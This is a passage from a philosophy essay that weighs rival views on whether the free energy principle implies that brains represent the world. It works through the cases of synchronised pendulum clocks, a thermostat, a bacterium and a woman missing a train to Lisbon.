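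Once the clocks have locked together, each carries information about the other. Suppose an observer reads the exact position of one clock and wants to know which eighth of its cycle the other is in. With the beam clamped, all eight are equally likely in the long run, so the answer has a surprisal of 2.08 nats. The observer can work out the answer when the clocks are locked, so its surprisal is then zero.

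Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the free energy principle would describe the synchronising of two clocks on a shared beam as inference. The beam is the Markov blanket, because the clocks are statistically independent of each other given the beam's motion. Each clock is a generative model of the other, and by synchronising it maximises the evidence for that model. Bruineberg and colleagues don't dispute the mathematics, but they think the description is unnecessary, since the coupling already explains everything the clocks do. They make the same point about Friston's computer simulation of a "primordial soup", in which clusters of simple particles came to predict what was happening outside them.

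The clocks illustrate the difference between being a model and having one. Each clock is a model of the other in the sense that their movements correspond. But neither has a model, because neither contains anything that it consults or compares with the other clock. The relation is also symmetrical, so there is no more reason to call one clock the agent than the other. And neither clock can be mistaken about the other, even when there is a gap of 30° between them or the beam is too stiff for them to synchronise.

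Bruineberg and colleagues interpret Friston's slogan that an agent is a model of its world in a modest sense. An animal is a model of its surroundings if its body and skills complement them and the two together tend towards a balance. They doubt that *E. coli*, a bacterium, makes inferences. For larger animals, they prefer to speak of readiness to act, which makes an apple inviting to a hungry person.

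This works well when the apple is there, but people also deal with things that are absent or haven't happened yet, which can't push on them as the beam pushes on a pendulum. Bruineberg and colleagues suggest that planning may reuse skills developed for dealing with present things, or may depend on props that people place in their surroundings. They leave it open whether some cases require representations. So the clocks show that the mathematics of the free energy principle can apply without a representation, but not that coupling is enough for everything an agent does.

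### An enacted model and an encoded estimate

Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, think both sides have overlooked a distinction in the mathematics. Free energy depends on two distributions, the generative model P(s, o) and the variational density Q(s), which is the agent's current estimate. They hold that brain states encode only the estimate, and that the agent enacts the generative model, meaning its behaviour as a whole brings about the relations the model describes.

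On this view, the firing rate of an animal's neurons may encode an estimate of the air temperature, but no group of neurons encodes the fact that warm air goes with warm skin, or that the animal's skin is usually at 33°C. Those relations hold because the animal keeps seeking warm places and avoiding cold ones. *Multiscale integration* similarly says that the generative model exists only insofar as it supports inference and the selection of actions.

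Ramstead and colleagues therefore regard the model as a control system rather than a picture of the world. They appeal to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem, which says that anything that regulates a system effectively must be a model of that system. In their reading, the model is there to help the organism survive, not to track the truth. They describe the organism's expectations as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

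This view leaves room for representation. Ramstead and colleagues accept that an organism's internal states resemble its surroundings in ways the organism exploits, which is what the realists wanted. They deny only that those states are the generative model. They can therefore accept the conclusion of the argument from error for the model but reject it for the estimates. But the rejoinder about the model's own standards then counts against them, because they measure an estimate's accuracy against a model that is neither true nor false.

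The claim that nothing encodes the model is also hard to reconcile with learning. When a rat learns that a tone precedes a shock, something in it changes, probably the strength of connections between neurons, and the change persists while the rat sleeps and isn't acting on what it learned. Defenders of the claim could say that these connections encode estimates of the model's parameters and so belong to the variational density. But then their disagreement with the realists would be largely verbal, since both sides would accept that the brain encodes what the realists call the model.

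### An armistice

Constant and colleagues propose that only some routes through the brain represent anything. The route used for planning does, because it relies on estimates of hidden states. Another links observations directly to actions, without such estimates. They call the resulting behaviour deontic action, because it often follows a social rule.

Their example is a driver who stops at a red light at four in the morning with nobody around. Suppose the driver has seen a red light 90% of the times they were stopping and 10% of the times they weren't, and that stopping and not stopping were equally common. On seeing red, the driver infers a 90% probability that they are stopping, and stops. They needn't consider whether a car is coming. Unlike a driver who was planning, one acting on this rule would not respond to learning that the road was empty.

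A route can also change from one type to the other. A parent whose child runs towards the sea has to judge the danger and run after her. After several visits to the beach, the feel of sand underfoot may be enough to make the parent take the child's hand.

Hohwy has raised the worry that the brain needs a rich model just to determine when a simple habit is appropriate. Constant and colleagues reply with the example of table tennis. While a game goes as expected, the player's brain handles small errors at a low level. If something unusual happens, the errors spread to higher levels and bring more of the player's knowledge into use, so no part of the brain has to choose in advance between habit and planning.

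This division of labour is sensible, and it affects behaviour in ways researchers can observe. The criterion behind it is odder. Constant and colleagues distinguish success as judged by the agent's model from success in dealing with the world. They count planning as representational partly because it has the first kind of success, whereas stopping at a light has only the second. But the argument from error was that success as judged by the model isn't enough. A better reason to call planning representational is that the traffic a driver predicts may fail to appear.

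### Whose model is it?

All these positions assume that the generative model belongs in some way to the agent. Van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, denies this. He argues that writers on the free energy principle conflate two senses of "model". A scientist models an animal by listing variables and the statistical relations between them, then concludes that the animal itself has a model and uses it to stay alive. Astronomers who calculate a comet's path don't suppose that the comet does the calculation, and van Es thinks a similar inference in biology needs its own argument.

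He adds that the usual criterion would count far too many things as models, because a great many things covary with their surroundings. He accepts that the covariation is real but rejects the inference from covariation to content. He also goes further than Ramsey's challenge, arguing that something could have all four of Gładziejewski's features without being a representation in any intuitive sense. The philosopher Mel Andrews takes a similar view in *The math is not the territory*, treating the free energy principle as a mathematical framework that implies nothing about any real system until a scientist applies it to one.

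If the model is the scientist's, the argument from error has a simple answer. The scientist's model represents the animal and can be wrong about it, even if the animal represents nothing. For example, the model might give the animal a normal temperature of 36°C when the true figure is 37°C.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reject the charge that they have confused a map with the territory. They describe the free energy principle as a theory of "inferences of inferences", in which the scientist's model describes things that themselves model their surroundings. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) develops this reply, saying that the principle gives us a map of the part of the territory that looks to an observer as if it were a map. This answers the simplest version of the charge,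 because saying that something looks as if it were a map doesn't confuse it with one. But van Es asks whether the animal really has a map, and a description of how things look to an observer can't answer that question.

In *The Idealized Mind* (2025), the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, a co-author of *A tale of two densities*, treats the model as an idealisation. According to Friston, the book's ninth chapter concludes that the brain has generative models and performs probabilistic inference only under an idealised description of it.

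In his response, Friston concedes that some versions of the theory contain "spherical cows", simplifications named after an old joke in which a physicist solves a dairy farmer's problem, but only for spherical cows in a vacuum. Predictive coding, for example, results from applying three standard simplifications to the brain's dynamics. But he denies that the general claim is a simplification of this kind. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and a velocity, and in Friston's view this description of its motion is exact at that scale, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. He thinks the activity of large groups of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference.

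Even if he is right about the neurons, the exactness of the inferential description is no evidence that the brain represents anything. If two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, every observation that fits one fits the other. The temperature equation exactly described water in a bath as moving down its own surprisal, though the water had no beliefs. The clocks also fit both an inferential and a mechanical description. Kirchhoff's position has a gap too, since an idealisation is usually an idealisation of something. A frictionless plane, for example, approximates real planes with little friction. If nothing in the brain even roughly resembles a model, it is hard to see why treating the brain as one should work.

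### A thermostat, a bacterium and a traveller

The clocks are an easy case, because almost nobody thinks they represent each other. The table shows what each position implies about three cases that are more revealing, although not all of the writers discuss every case.

| Position | Clocks | Thermostat | Bacterium | Person planning a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brain contains a map | No | No | Probably not | Yes |
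| Coupling suffices | No | No | Doubtful | Left open |
| The agent enacts the model and encodes an estimate | An estimate at most | An estimate at most | An estimate, but no encoded model | An estimate, but no encoded model |
| Some pathways represent | No | No | Probably not | Yes, except when acting from habit |
| The model is the scientist's | No | No | No | Not by virtue of the free energy principle |
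| The model is an idealisation | Only under an idealised description | Only under an idealised description | Only under an idealised description | Only under an idealised description |

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as it warms and switches the heating off at 20°C. The bend changes with the temperature and controls the heating, so it has two of the features of a map, at least in a thin sense. But the thermostat can't use the strip to prepare for tomorrow's weather, and it can't detect its own mistakes. If someone holds a candle under the strip in a cold room, the heating goes off and stays off. People would call this an error because they know what the thermostat is for, but that standard comes from its designer, and a description of the strip's movements wouldn't include it.

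A bacterium's receptors get their function from its ancestry rather than from a designer. Suppose that a bacterium swims towards a chemical that resembles its food but that it can't digest. It has made a mistake judged by the function of its receptors, though not judged by its own long-run behaviour, because this is what such bacteria do. Teleosemantics, which judges by function, therefore gives a clearer verdict than any position in the table, but it implies that very simple organisms represent things. Those who find this too generous can add Gładziejewski's requirement of detachability, which the bacterium fails because it responds only to what is touching it or touched it a moment ago.

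Suppose a woman plans to take the last train to Lisbon. She consults an old timetable, concludes that the train leaves at ten, arrives at 9.45 and finds that it left at nine. Her belief guided what she did, it concerned a train that wasn't yet there, and it was false. She also discovers the error and can work out whether she had the wrong timetable or misread the right one. All four features of a map are present, and her error is judged against the train, not her own model. An account based on coupling could point out that she relied on a prop, the timetable. But the timetable is itself a representation, and it misled her only because she understood what was printed on it.

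### Acting for reasons

People usually explain such an action by giving the agent's reasons. The woman went to the station at 9.45 because she wanted to reach Lisbon and believed the train left at ten. This belief was false, so the explanation requires something for her to be wrong about.

Realists can take it almost literally. Her belief is part of her brain's model, and its content helps to explain where she went. Gładziejewski suggests that the comparison with maps could cover her goal too, since a cross on a map can mark a destination as well as a present position. But much of the model's content, such as its predictions of edges and patches of light, is nothing anyone would call a reason, so realists still have to say which contents are the woman's own reasons and which are merely events in her visual system.

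Enactivists look for reasons in the situation. Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, describes someone standing under a shower that is too hot. Any experiment they do will confirm the hypothesis that the water is too hot, so a brain that only tested hypotheses would have no motive to turn the tap. He thinks theories based on regulating the body do better, but explain purposes only when these concern something like temperature. On his own account, the person's needs and skills make the tap stand out as something to turn, and the person turns it without first forming a goal. This describes the shower well but explains less about the woman on the platform, because nothing about the station at 9.45 prompted her to catch a train that had gone.

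If agents enact their models, her estimate of the departure time can serve as a belief, but her goal is harder to find. Ramstead and colleagues call the generative model a norm that specifies what ought to be the case given the kind of creature one is. This description fits eating and keeping warm better than a single trip to Lisbon, which she may never have made before and which her past behaviour doesn't entail.

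The armistice allows both kinds of explanation. The woman had reasons for going to the station, but the driver at the empty junction may have had none at the moment of stopping. Asked why they stopped, the driver would cite the red light that triggered the action, not a belief about traffic. Constant and colleagues mention athletes who, asked about a winning shot, answer that they just did it. The driver and the athletes may have had reasons earlier, when they learned the rule or practised the shot.

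For van Es, the free energy principle doesn't supply anyone's reasons, so it can't undermine them, and we settle whether the woman believed that the train left at ten by asking her and watching what she does. Kirchhoff's view implies that explaining her trip by probabilities in her brain may be useful without being literally true. Friston's "as if" has a less welcome consequence. The description doesn't distinguish acting for a reason from being pushed by a beam if she seems to act on a belief in exactly the sense that one clock seems to infer the other's position. To distinguish them, one has to look inside the agent for something that it uses to deal with absent things and that could be wrong about them.
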